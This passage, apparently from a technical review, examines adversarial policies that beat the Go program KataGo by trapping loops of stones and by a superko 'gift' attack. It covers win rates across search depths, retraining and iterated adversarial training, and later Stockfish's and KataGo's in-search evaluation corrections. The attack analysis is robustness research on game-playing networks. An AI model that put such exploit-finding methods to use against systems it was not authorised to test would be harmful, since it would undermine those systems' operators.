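The adversary trained only against KataGo without search, so one trained against KataGo with search might have done better. Wang and colleagues describe a similar attack by Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind, whose adversary beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suspects that this attack also exploited passes at the end of the game. If so, the 32-visit limit applies to the KataGo adversary and not to passing errors in general.

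Wu describes another short-range error in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the team's later work. An adversary trained against a newer network gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition prevents it from recapturing. The network's policy and value both miss this. Wu says search corrects this error more easily than it corrects errors about cyclic groups because the whole sequence takes only two or three moves.

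### Win rates against the cyclic adversary

Wang and colleagues next blocked early passes with a hand-written rule and trained the adversary that captures loops. The table shows how often this adversary beat the 2022 network. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
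| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo was free to pass early in these games, so the rule against early passing did not create the weakness. With that rule in place, the adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In every row but the first, the program is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits when it won all 20 games against four leading professionals.

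The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, with 95% confidence intervals of about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%. The difference between one million and ten million visits could therefore be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that.

The Elo scale gives a rough measure of how much the extra search helped KataGo. The adversary's 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and its 72% win rate at ten million visits to a lead of about 160. KataGo therefore gained about 460 points, or about 135 for each tenfold increase in visits. In games between KataGo networks, Wang and colleagues put the gain from 1,600 to 80,000 visits at about 834 points, or about 490 per tenfold increase. That figure is partly an extrapolation, but the difference is large. A tenfold increase in visits gained KataGo less than a third as many points against this adversary as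 against other KataGo networks.

The adversary won with far less search than KataGo, which at ten million visits searched over 16,000 times as much. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more did not help. Tseng and colleagues later trained three other adversaries against retrained networks. Even without any search, these won 13% to 29% of games against victims using 512 visits.

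The win rate also depends on how long the adversary has trained. After about 220 million training steps, it won consistently against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. It then switched to capturing loops and still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. By the time the adversary had used 7.6% as much compute as KataGo's training, it was winning 94% of games at 4,096 visits, even though KataGo's network and search had not changed. If Wang and colleagues had stopped training halfway, they could have concluded that 4,096 visits were enough to correct the error.

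### Other reasons for a falling win rate

More search can help KataGo win more games without making it better at recognising a threatened loop. One reason is that a long search often leads KataGo away from the moves its policy prior favours, so the adversary's predictions become less accurate.

Wang and colleagues checked this with an older version of the adversary, which had trained for 498 million steps against KataGo using at most 256 visits. This version won less often as KataGo searched more when it relied on its usual predictions of KataGo's moves, but it won every game when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. Exact simulation multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's visit count, so they could test it only against fairly short searches.

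At one million visits, Wang and colleagues looked at individual positions instead. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games at that setting. Pelrine found that in five of the nine, it had trapped a loop of KataGo's stones and reached a winning position, then made a mistake that let KataGo break out. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of those five games and had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search. Simulating 10 visits corrected the mistake in two positions, 100 visits in three, 10,000 in four and 100,000 in all five.

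Had the adversary won those five games, its win rate at one million visits would have been 92% instead of 82%. More than half of KataGo's wins at that level therefore depended on the adversary's mistakes. KataGo may have deserved some credit for finding the moves that saved it, but an experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that the adversary often throws away a won position several times in one game, and that an opponent can stumble on the refutation without any sign of having recognised the danger.

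A program that searches more might also form fewer loops. Wang and colleagues compare this to disliking mushrooms, which makes a person less likely to eat a poisonous one but no better at identifying it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in most of the games KataGo won at one million visits, it had let the adversary trap a loop. The adversary may also have been less prepared for the longer searches, because it had never trained against more than 131,072 visits.

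Wang and colleagues probably weakened KataGo in the longest searches by using many parallel threads. To finish the games in a reasonable time, they used 10 threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. For a fixed number of visits, a program usually plays worse with more threads, because each thread chooses where to search before the results from the others are available. With ten million visits on a single thread, KataGo might have won more than 28% of its games, but they would have taken far longer.

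### Testing the last chance to save the loop

To separate KataGo's judgement from the adversary's, Wang and colleagues took positions from games that KataGo had lost and reran the search with more visits. KataGo searched the same position each time, with the loop already on the board, so the adversary's predictions no longer mattered.

Pelrine selected ten positions by hand from games that KataGo had lost to the older adversary at 1,600 visits per move. Each was the last position in which KataGo could still have won with perfect play. Pelrine also chose positions where the important moves clearly won or clearly lost, because in many Go positions a player can postpone the decision by making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Such a move doesn't change the result, so it gives little evidence of whether the program has recognised the danger.

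Wang and colleagues ran the same test on six positions from other games against the same adversary. These positions had especially short traps, in which the adversary could capture the loop on the third move after KataGo's mistake. The table shows which kind of move KataGo ranked first.

| Visits | Ten selected positions: winning | Inconclusive | Losing | Six short traps: winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
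| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

At 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten selected positions and five of the six short traps. In the remaining short trap, it still chose wrongly at one million visits but found the right move at 2.5 million and ten million. According to FAR AI's published records, KataGo lost all 16 games by 27.5 to 154.5 points, although one correct move would have kept each game winnable.

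KataGo needed a surprising amount of search to see even these short traps. Ramanujan and colleagues, whose work on chess traps appears above, expected traps only a few plies deep to be very rare in Go. Here the adversary moves, KataGo replies and the adversary captures the loop, yet KataGo did not see the danger in any of the six positions with 5,000 visits.

The network's error affects the search on both players' turns. On KataGo's turns, the network rates almost any move as winning, so the saving move doesn't stand out. On the adversary's turns, it rates nearly every move as equally lost, so little directs the search toward the one that threatens the loop.

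The improvement was not perfectly steady. In one position, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive move at 100,000 and a winning move again at 250,000. KataGo's search is also partly random, so repeating it at 1,600 visits might have produced a winning move in some positions. But randomness can't explain most of the gain, because even 5,000 visits, about three times as many, produced a winning move in only two of the 16 positions.

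The sample is small because a strong player had to analyse each position. Choosing clear-cut positions may have made the test easier than typical play, where KataGo has more ways to postpone the decision. The test checks only whether KataGo chooses the right move, not whether it evaluates the position correctly.

The adversary that produced these positions had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. A search of 500,000 visits is almost 2,000 times as large, so these results provide little evidence about adversaries trained against deep search.

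### Longer traps against deeper search

The final version of the adversary set longer traps than the older version. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits and 25 of the older version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits. In each game, they found the last position from which KataGo could have won and counted the moves from there until the adversary could capture the loop. They replaced one game because it contained an unusually complicated ko fight.

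The older adversary's traps took a mean of 6.36 moves (standard deviation 2.87), and the final adversary's took 8.36 (standard deviation 2.69). If the two groups had the same average, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Six of the older adversary's traps took only three moves, while none of the final adversary's took fewer than five. Pelrine also judged the final adversary's positions to be more complex, with more plausible moves.

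If the policy prior assigns a low probability to either of the two extra moves, the search may need many times more visits to reach the capture, as the earlier calculation with pairs of unlikely moves showed.

The count depends on which delaying moves it includes. Wang and colleagues counted the moves in the fastest possible capture, plus any delaying moves that KataGo actually played. Including every delay KataGo could have played would have added many moves that didn't affect the search, while excluding all delays would have left out some that did.

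In a game that FAR AI describes, KataGo, playing with 4,096 visits, put its chance of winning at 91% on move 248 and below 1% on move 250. The estimate rose above 99% at move 254, fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and fell below 1% again at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the loop. The swings came during a ko fight and look like the horizon effect, with forcing moves repeatedly delaying the capture beyond the search's range.

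Wang and colleagues think the adversary probably learned to prefer longer traps while training against deeper search. Its training history supports this. When it was capturing loops but still losing to KataGo at 4,096 visits, its traps were often shorter than three moves. All its successful attacks at that setting seemed to need traps of at least three moves. Towards the end of training, its traps grew longer and it began to win consistently.

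Selection could account for part of the difference. At ten million visits, KataGo presumably escapes from the shorter traps, which leaves the longer ones among the adversary's wins. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect cannot be substantial because the adversary won about three quarters of the games, but that may be too confident. In the extreme case where KataGo escaped from exactly the shortest quarter of the traps, and trap lengths followed a bell curve with the older group's spread, selection alone would have raised the mean by about 1.2 moves, more than half of the two-move difference. Testing the final adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits would separate the two explanations, since the existing comparison changes both the adversary and the search.

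### A billion visits

Wang and colleagues then took five positions from randomly chosen games that the final adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits. As before, each position was KataGo's last chance to win. Given a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. In the original games, it had lost by 97.5 to 189.5 points.

A user in the forum thread *KataGo speeds of different hardwares* measured about 6,500 visits per second on a modern gaming graphics card with a newer KataGo network. At that speed, 500,000 visits take a little over a minute and a billion take about 43 hours. Wang and colleagues note that a billion visits is around a hundred times more than programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

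| Source of the positions | Visits in the original game | Visits in the test | Winning moves found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adversary, selected positions | 1,600 | 500,000 | 8 of 10 |
| Older adversary, short traps | 1,600 | 500,000 | 5 of 6 |
| Final adversary | 1 million | 1 billion | 0 of 5 |

The final adversary's positions were harder even relative to the search that had already failed, since they received a thousand times that search and the others received about 300 times. Small samples alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because a split as uneven as eight out of ten and none out of five would occur less than 1% of the time if the ten selected positions and the last five were equally hard.

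Five failures are consistent with a wide range of success rates. If a billion visits could correct 45% of such positions, the search would still miss all five about one time in twenty. So the result rules out a search that corrects most of these positions, but not one that corrects a substantial minority.

This result is also compatible with KataGo's wins at ten million visits. All five positions came from games in which KataGo had already missed every earlier chance to save the loop. In other games it may save the loop long before the last chance, or the adversary may make a mistake. The test does not show why the billion-visit searches failed. KataGo may have given the saving move few visits, or examined it many times without finding that the alternatives lose the loop.

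### Whether search is a defence

Wang and colleagues call search "a valid tool for improving robustness", but they also write that it "is not a practical defense against the attack". The position tests are the best evidence for the first claim, because KataGo chose better moves in identical positions when it searched longer. The second is based on the attack's 72% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits, which FAR AI also cites, and on the billion-visit test.

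The conclusions are consistent because they depend on whether the adversary keeps training. More search makes KataGo safer against a fixed adversary, and half a million visits corrected most of the older adversary's traps. An adversary that keeps training can look for traps that the longer search still misses, and it doesn't need to search as much as KataGo during play. The final adversary beat KataGo using 600 visits per move.

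Training such an adversary does take more compute when KataGo searches longer. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it used about 14% as much compute, largely because KataGo had to search deeply in the later games. Only the first attacker needs that compute, because others can copy the strategy from the game records, as Pelrine did.

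## Whether retrained Go networks gain more from search

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on cyclic positions like those in which it had lost. Retraining reduces the evaluator's error, so a search might need far fewer visits to correct the remaining error. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained networks and measured how often they won as KataGo searched more.

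### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

Wu wrote a set of positions based on the adversary's games and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. KataGo played these games to the end, so when one side captured a loop the network had scored as safe, the result contradicted the score. The share of games started this way later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of cyclic position.

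*Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project website, reports that the retrained KataGo network of May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original adversary without search. The 2022 network had lost every game against it without search, and won only 28% with ten million visits per move.

The adversary was retrained too. After another 168 million training steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still captured loops, but now built them along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

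Tseng and colleagues next attacked the network of December 2023, which had trained on cyclic positions for a year. They called their adversary "continuous" because they kept updating the version of KataGo it trained against. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits, almost always with the same arrangement of stones inside the loop. They suspect that retraining had left fewer arrangements that worked.

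In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the training set. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a "big" adversary, named for its larger, oblong loops, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network.

That last step took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. It needed so little compute because the adversary started from a version that could already capture loops. Including all the earlier training, the adversary took 9% as much compute as KataGo.

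### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could only add positions that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to find the attacks first by alternately training a victim and an adversary. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When the victim's win rate levelled off, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this nine times.

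At 256 visits per move, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on but rarely reached 100%. Search could easily correct some of the remaining errors. By the end of its training, the final victim won 74% of games against the latest adversary at eight visits and about 97% at 300.

These results didn't carry over to the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

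All nine adversaries captured loops, but the group inside the loop changed from round to round. The second adversary made it very large, the seventh and eighth included ko fights, and the ninth settled on a diamond of four stones. A person who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. The victims learned to handle the shapes they had seen but still failed on new ones.

Training the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. Learning to beat a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, and the compute needed to find new attacks limits how many rounds are feasible. The final victim also became somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original 2022 network when both programs used 4,096 visits.

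### Comparing the gain with ordinary play

Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as how quickly a program's win rate against an opponent rises as the program uses more computation per move. Their overall measure is the slowest such rise across all the opponents an attacker might train.

To judge whether a rate is slow, they compare it with the program's rate against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The copy hasn't trained to exploit the program's errors, so this rate indicates how much extra search helps in ordinary play. It is also an upper bound on the overall measure, which is the slowest rate against any possible opponent, including the copy.

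If KataGo and its copy both use 4,096 visits, each wins half the games. Suppose KataGo then increases its search 16-fold, to 65,536 visits. The earlier estimate for games between KataGo networks was a gain of about 490 Elo points per tenfold increase in visits. At that rate, KataGo gains about 590 points and the copy's win rate drops to about 3%. Over the same range, the ninth adversary's win rate dropped only from 59% to 42%, equivalent to a gain of about 120 points for the victim.

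The table shows the same conversion for each adversary. It includes two more that Tseng and colleagues trained only against the final victim. The "atari" adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the "stalling" adversary passes for its first few moves. Every adversary used 600 visits per move.

| Victim | Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Victim's Elo gain per tenfold increase |
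|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | – | 65% | 27% | 230 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | – | 75% | 56% | 120 |
| Final iterated victim | Ninth | – | 59% | 42% | 100 |
| Final iterated victim | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 890 |
| Final iterated victim | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 1,010 |

Against the first three adversaries, extra search helped the victim between a fifth and a half as much as it does in ordinary play. Against the atari and stalling adversaries, it helped at least as much as in ordinary play. According to an estimate on KataGo's training website, doubling the program's speed adds 150 to 250 points, or roughly 500 to 830 per tenfold increase. That estimate comes from games at several hundred visits, so it applies better to the lower range of the table.

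The 2022 network gained about 135 points per tenfold increase in visits against the original adversary. The retrained networks gained between 100 and 230 against the strongest adversaries that Tseng and colleagues found for them, so retraining did not clearly make search more effective. However, the retrained networks lost less often at the same number of visits. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary beat the 2022 network in 97% of games, while the new adversaries beat the retrained networks in 59% to 75%. The May 2024 network also lost less often at 65,536 visits than the 2022 network did at ten million.

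### Why some attacks fail against longer searches

A game won by the atari adversary suggests why eight times as much search can nearly eliminate an attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build its loop partly from bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones separated by a one-space gap. If the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the defender plays the other to keep the pairs connected.

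In the game that *Iterated adversarial training* describes, the adversary threatened to split these joints one after another. The victim connected each time, and each connection used up one of the loop's liberties. When the victim connected again at move 222, the adversary captured the whole loop on the next move. The victim could instead have captured one of the adversary's many stones in atari.

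The victim searched with 512 visits and missed a capture one ply away. The waiting times calculated earlier for AlphaZero's rule may explain why. Under that rule, a reply with a prior of 1% and a value gap of 0.5 gets its first visit after about 1,600 visits, so a 512-visit search misses it and a 4,096-visit search finds it. KataGo uses different settings, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

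Traps that beat longer searches seem to take longer to complete. In one of the big adversary's wins at 65,536 visits, KataGo made the decisive mistake on move 198 and lost the loop on move 233. In a win by the continuous adversary at the same setting, the last chance to avoid the capture came at move 210, and the capture came at move 217. These are single games, and some of the moves before each capture may only have delayed it. A trap that works at 65,536 visits must also be hard for a search to find, so the choice of games partly explains any such difference.

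The adversaries' training doesn't fully explain the difference either. Tseng and colleagues trained all five against at most 1,024 visits, and the ninth, atari and stalling adversaries against at most 512. Yet the ninth won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

They suggest two other explanations. One is total compute. Including the training of the versions they started from, the continuous, big and ninth adversaries used between about 3,700 and 7,300 GPU-days, while the atari and stalling adversaries used about 1,400 and 2,400. The other is that an adversary tends to keep refining whichever weakness it finds first, so its starting point matters. The atari adversary started from an early version that could beat KataGo only without search. But the stalling adversary still failed at 4,096 visits, even though it started from the fully trained original adversary, which had already beaten the 2022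 network at high visit counts.

How quickly a program gains from search therefore depends on its opponent as well as on the program itself. The final victim gains 100 points against one opponent and 1,000 against another from the same increase in visits. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the atari and stalling adversaries, they might have concluded that 4,096 visits made the victim safe.

The figures for KataGo have the same limitation. At 65,536 visits, the continuous adversary won 27% of games against the December 2023 network, and the big adversary, which was trained against the later network, won 35%. The big adversary's win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it because games against longer searches required too much computation. Further training might have raised the win rates in the table, especially at 65,536 visits, which none of these adversaries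 had trained against.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't involve a loop. Their "gift" adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

KataGo starts with one stone inside the adversary's area and adds a second beside it. The adversary captures both with a single move. KataGo could normally recapture the stone the adversary just played, but that would restore the board as it stood before KataGo added its second stone. These games use positional superko, a stricter form of the ko rule that forbids repeating any earlier board position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses the extra move to complete a second eye (an enclosed empty point), which saves a group that should have died.

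*Positional adversarial training* follows one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. At move 206 it offered the adversary two stones when this was still harmless, and it repeated the offer several times. After the adversary formed its first eye at move 263, another gift would save the adversary's group. KataGo made such a gift at move 344 and a similar one on the other side of the board at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

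The error is strange because KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. Tseng and colleagues add that KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without that rule. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because similar shapes are usually harmless and the exact repetition rule almost never affects the result of a game.

The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply above 512 visits because the mistake it exploits plays out so quickly. People's attempts to copy the attacks also suggest that search corrects this mistake more easily than a mistake about a loop. Pelrine used the gift attack to beat the December 2023 network when it played without search, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. Against the same network, Pelrine captured a loop at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. With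 the big adversary's method, Pelrine won at 4,096 visits on the third try.

Retraining stopped this particular gift attack, at least at 512 visits. After Wu added positions from the adversary's games to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

### Changing the network as well as its training

Ju and colleagues instead tested ResTNet, the network described earlier that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. On a 9-by-9 board, the best arrangement they tried repeated a pattern of two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block. It won 60.8% of games against a group of KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for a purely convolutional network and 39.9% for a pure transformer.

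The attack rates given earlier, 24% for ResTNet and 70% for the convolutional network, come from full-board games against the original adversary. Ju and colleagues used 24 openings that already contained a loop and played each 30 times.

They also measured how accurately each network predicted who would own the stones in the loop, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 for every stone would give an error of 1, so ResTNet did no better on average than that. But an error of 1 could also come from predicting the correct owner with full confidence for about three quarters of the stones and the wrong owner with full confidence for the rest, which would fit the 24% attack rate.

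This is evidence that ResTNet is a better evaluator against a known attack. KataGo's retrained networks passed a similar test before new adversaries beat them, and Ju and colleagues did not train an adversary against ResTNet. They also report only one attack rate for each network, rather than rates at different visit counts, so we can't tell from their results whether ResTNet gains more from search.

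### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has moved to transformers. According to its training website, the first official version to support them came out in July 2026, and the project began switching self-play to them in late August. By mid-September, the developers reported that training was going well, although they suspected that technical problems were still limiting the new networks' strength.

Nobody appears to have published a test of newly trained adversaries against KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable, but they had not trained it on cyclic positions. If KataGo still starts some self-play games from such positions, its new networks combine that training with a transformer architecture, and researchers have so far tested those two changes only separately.

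KataGo lost a public match in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin won 2–1, receiving a two-stone handicap. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the deciding game, Shin avoided major fights and won by 11.5 points through secure territory, so that game tested KataGo's general strength and is not evidence about loops.

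Wu doubts that more examples can completely solve the problem. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu explains that a race between groups to capture each other can depend on their liberties, the size of their eyes and any ko fights, and may involve three or four groups at once. A loop adds more cases to each combination. It also breaks a rule of thumb about which eyes are real, because a looped group can live with two eyes that would be false in an ordinary group. Wu expects the network to still fail on some combination of these factors.

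## Engines that correct their evaluator while searching

Retraining corrects an evaluator between games, using positions somebody has already found. An engine can also correct its evaluator during a game by comparing the evaluator's scores with search results. If the evaluator gives a position +1.0 but a search from that position returns +0.7, the evaluator probably overrates similar positions too, so the engine can lower their scores before searching them.

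Stockfish corrects its evaluator during search using a set of tables called correction history. The idea came from another chess engine, Caissa, according to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*.

### What Stockfish stores

The first version grouped positions by pawn structure, meaning the squares of both sides' pawns. Pawns move less often than pieces, so many positions in a search share a structure. For each structure and side to move, Stockfish keeps one number, which is positive if searches have tended to return a higher score than the evaluator and negative if lower.

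Stockfish updates the number after it searches a position, but it leaves out cases that reveal little about the structure. It skips positions where the best move is a capture, presumably because the evaluator's error then comes from the pending capture. It also skips some results because alpha-beta search often establishes only that a score is at most or at least some value. If the evaluator's score is +1.0, a result of "at most +0.7" shows that the score is too high, but Stockfish ignores a result of "at least +0.7" because it doesn't show whether the score is wrong.

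Positions with similar piece placement can also share an error. In *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, Xu (2024) added several groupings by piece placement, borrowed from the engines Sirius and Starzix. A 2025 copy of Stockfish's search code combines five numbers, one each for the pawns, the knights and bishops, White's pieces other than pawns, Black's pieces other than pawns, and the last two moves.

### One update, with numbers

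Stockfish's code scores positions in internal units, and 356 units correspond to roughly a 50% chance of winning, or about one pawn.

Suppose the evaluator's score for a position is E, including any earlier correction, and a search to depth d returns R. Stockfish calculates

b = (R − E) × d / 8

and limits b to the range from −256 to +256. A deeper search therefore counts for more. Stockfish multiplies b by a fixed weight for each grouping (111/128 for pawns, for example) and then changes the stored number h to

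h + b − h|b| / 1,024.

This formula, from a 2026 copy of Stockfish's table code, keeps h between −1,024 and +1,024 because each update adds less as h approaches the limit.

In this example, the evaluator scores a position at +356, an eight-ply search returns +256, and all five stored numbers start at zero, so b is −100. The last column shows how much each number changes the evaluator's score for the next position that shares the feature.

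| Grouping | Stored number | Change in score, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Pawns | −86 | −5.0 |
| Knights and bishops | −114 | −6.5 |
| White's pieces other than pawns | −126 | −8.8 |
| Black's pieces other than pawns | −126 | −8.8 |
| Last two moves | −111 | −5.5 |

A position in another branch may differ only in where a White rook stands. Because its pawns, knights, bishops and Black pieces are the same, its score falls by about 20 units, a fifth of the error the search found. If the pawns match but the pieces differ, the score falls by only 5.

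A second identical update would move the pawn number from −86 to −165. In practice the second gap would usually be smaller, because E already includes the first correction. The updates stop when the evaluator's corrected score agrees with the search.

Stockfish also treats a large correction, in either direction, as a sign that the evaluator is unreliable. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, made the engine require a wider margin before pruning such a position. The 2025 code also searches moves in these positions up to about 1.3 plies deeper. This makes Stockfish less likely to discard a refutation because of a score that has already proved wrong.

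Stockfish keeps its corrections from one move to the next but normally erases them before a new game, so it has to build up corrections for the same blind spot again in each game.

### Why a fortress may leave no error to record

If all five numbers reach their limit, the total correction in the 2025 code is 312 units, or about 0.9 pawns. The limit in the first version was 32 units, less than a tenth of a pawn. If the evaluator scores a fortress at +7, correction history can lower that score only to about +6.1.

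A more basic problem is that Stockfish records an error only when E and R differ. In the earlier proof, White always has a quiet move that leads back to positions scored at +3 or more, so the search returns about the same score as the evaluator. b is then close to zero, and Stockfish records no error however many positions it examines.

Correction history is better suited to blind spots that end in a visible loss. If a rook gets trapped behind certain pawns, Stockfish can lower the score of other branches with the same pawns, but only after the search has reached the loss of the rook in one branch.

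### Shrinking scores as the fifty-move count rises

Stockfish's evaluator has a separate adjustment that requires no such discovery. In the 2025 version of Stockfish's evaluation code, the final score is

v × (1 − c/212),

where v is the score before the adjustment and c is the fifty-move count in plies. The score shrinks steadily but is still 53% of v when c is 99, one ply before the draw.

Developers introduced this partly because of fortresses. Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, first reduced endgame scores as the count rose, and found that the evaluation moved towards a draw in fortresses. Nicolet (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200514-1834*, revised the method after games in which a pawn move turned a blocked position into a lost endgame, much as in Rybka's loss to Nakamura. A month later, Nicolet (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200610-1107*, applied the reduction directly to the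 whole evaluation, partly to strengthen its effect in fortresses with heavy pieces.

Other programmers shrink scores more sharply. The forum discussion *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* (Ras and syzygy, 2025) compares Stockfish's rule with the one in Ras's engine, which starts after 40 quiet plies and reduces the score to 10% of its original value by ply 100. The table applies both rules to a fortress that the evaluator scores at +7.

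| Plies without a pawn move or capture | Stockfish | Ras's engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7.0 | +7.0 |
| 40 | +5.7 | +7.0 |
| 80 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| 99 | +3.7 | +0.8 |

Ras wants the engine to avoid running into the fifty-move limit and then making a bad move to reset the count, and calls this "not really an Elo question, more of style".

The adjustment can also encourage such moves earlier. Suppose White's quiet moves are worth +3.0 before shrinking, and a pawn sacrifice that resets the count is worth +2.0. Once the count reaches 71, the quiet moves score less than +2.0 and the sacrifice looks better. The sacrifice may be a good winning attempt, but the rule shrinks the scores of won and drawn positions by the same proportion, so it doesn't show whether the sacrifice is needed or safe.

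In Stockfish, the shrinking scores can also create an error that correction history records. If the evaluator scores a fortress at +3.0 when the fifty-move count is zero, the same evaluation shrinks to about +2.7 after 20 quiet plies. The search then returns a lower score than the evaluator first gave, and Stockfish lowers its scores for positions with those pawns and pieces. If White could make progress, a capture or pawn move would reset the count and the gap would be smaller. Together, the two mechanisms could help Stockfish distinguish a fortress from a winning position. This follows from the code, but nobody appears to have measured how much it helps.

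Stockfish saves the scores of positions it has searched, which can interfere when it meets the same position again with a much higher count. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848* (2020), saving the count with each position makes Stockfish weaker overall. The developers instead stopped it from relying on saved scores when the count is close to 100. In the 2025 code, this starts at a count of 90.

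### What changed in Stockfish 18 and 19

The Stockfish developers report that version 18 improves on stalemates as well as fortresses, and they did publish tests of one refinement for stalemates. Checking every frontier position for stalemate would take too much time, so Stockfish could miss that its opponent could draw by giving up the last piece able to move. pb00067 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232*, added a check for the most common case, where capturing a rook or queen leaves the defender with only a king and pawns. The change also stops the engine from pruning certain sacrifices that may force stalemate.

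In pb00067's example, Stockfish 16 found the drawing move in less than a second, while version 16.1 took about a minute and a half and 17.1 took three minutes. The newer versions were stronger overall, and pb00067 attributes their slower times here to differences in how well the networks evaluate positions with little mobility.

No such test seems to exist for fortresses. Correction history could improve their scores, but it can change a score by at most about 0.9 pawns, so it is unlikely to have turned large misjudgements into draws on its own.

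The change in version 19 may matter more. Since version 16.1, Stockfish had used a second, smaller network to save time. In the 2025 code, the small network scored positions where one side was far ahead in material, and the engine used the large network for these positions only if the small network's score was close to even. The large network therefore never evaluated a fortress with a large material imbalance if the small network had given it a falsely high score.

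Stockfish 19 dropped the small network and, according to its notes, plays better in positions that this network had handled poorly. The long delay in pb00067's example began with the version that introduced the small network. This suggests that version 19 should evaluate some fortresses better, but the notes contain no test of fortresses. Correction history was still in use in August 2026, when Paprzycki (2026) made it faster in *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301*.

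### KataGo's subtree value bias correction

KataGo applies the same idea to MCTS. It compares the network's value for a position with the average value the search finds in the positions below it, and treats the difference as the network's bias. It then adjusts the values of other positions with the same last move and surrounding stones.

Suppose the network gives White +0.60 after a move in a corner fight, but the positions that follow average +0.40, so the bias is +0.20. The same corner fight will appear in many other branches, after the players have exchanged moves elsewhere. If the network scores one of these positions at +0.50 and KataGo removes, say, half the bias, the search uses +0.40 in its averages instead.

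KataGo's notes for version 1.8.0, which introduced the method, estimate a gain in general strength of 20 to 50 Elo points in searches of several thousand visits. They report no separate result for blind spots.

Grouping by local pattern works better for corner fights than for cyclic groups. Whether a loop is closed can depend on stones far from the last move, so two positions may look the same locally even though only one contains a loop. If the search sees the loop captured in one branch, the correction may also miss other branches where the danger is the same but the last move was elsewhere.

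The method failed in one known case, when KataGo applied the same correction to unrelated positions after a pass. A pass adds no stone, so these positions have no local pattern to tell them apart. KataGo version 1.16.4, released in October 2025, stopped using the correction after passes.

That version also introduced an experimental cache for people who analyse games, which is off by default. If the user follows a line far enough for KataGo to find a move it had missed, the cache stores the result. When the user steps back to an earlier position, the search is then much more likely to find the same move.

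### When the environment changes after training

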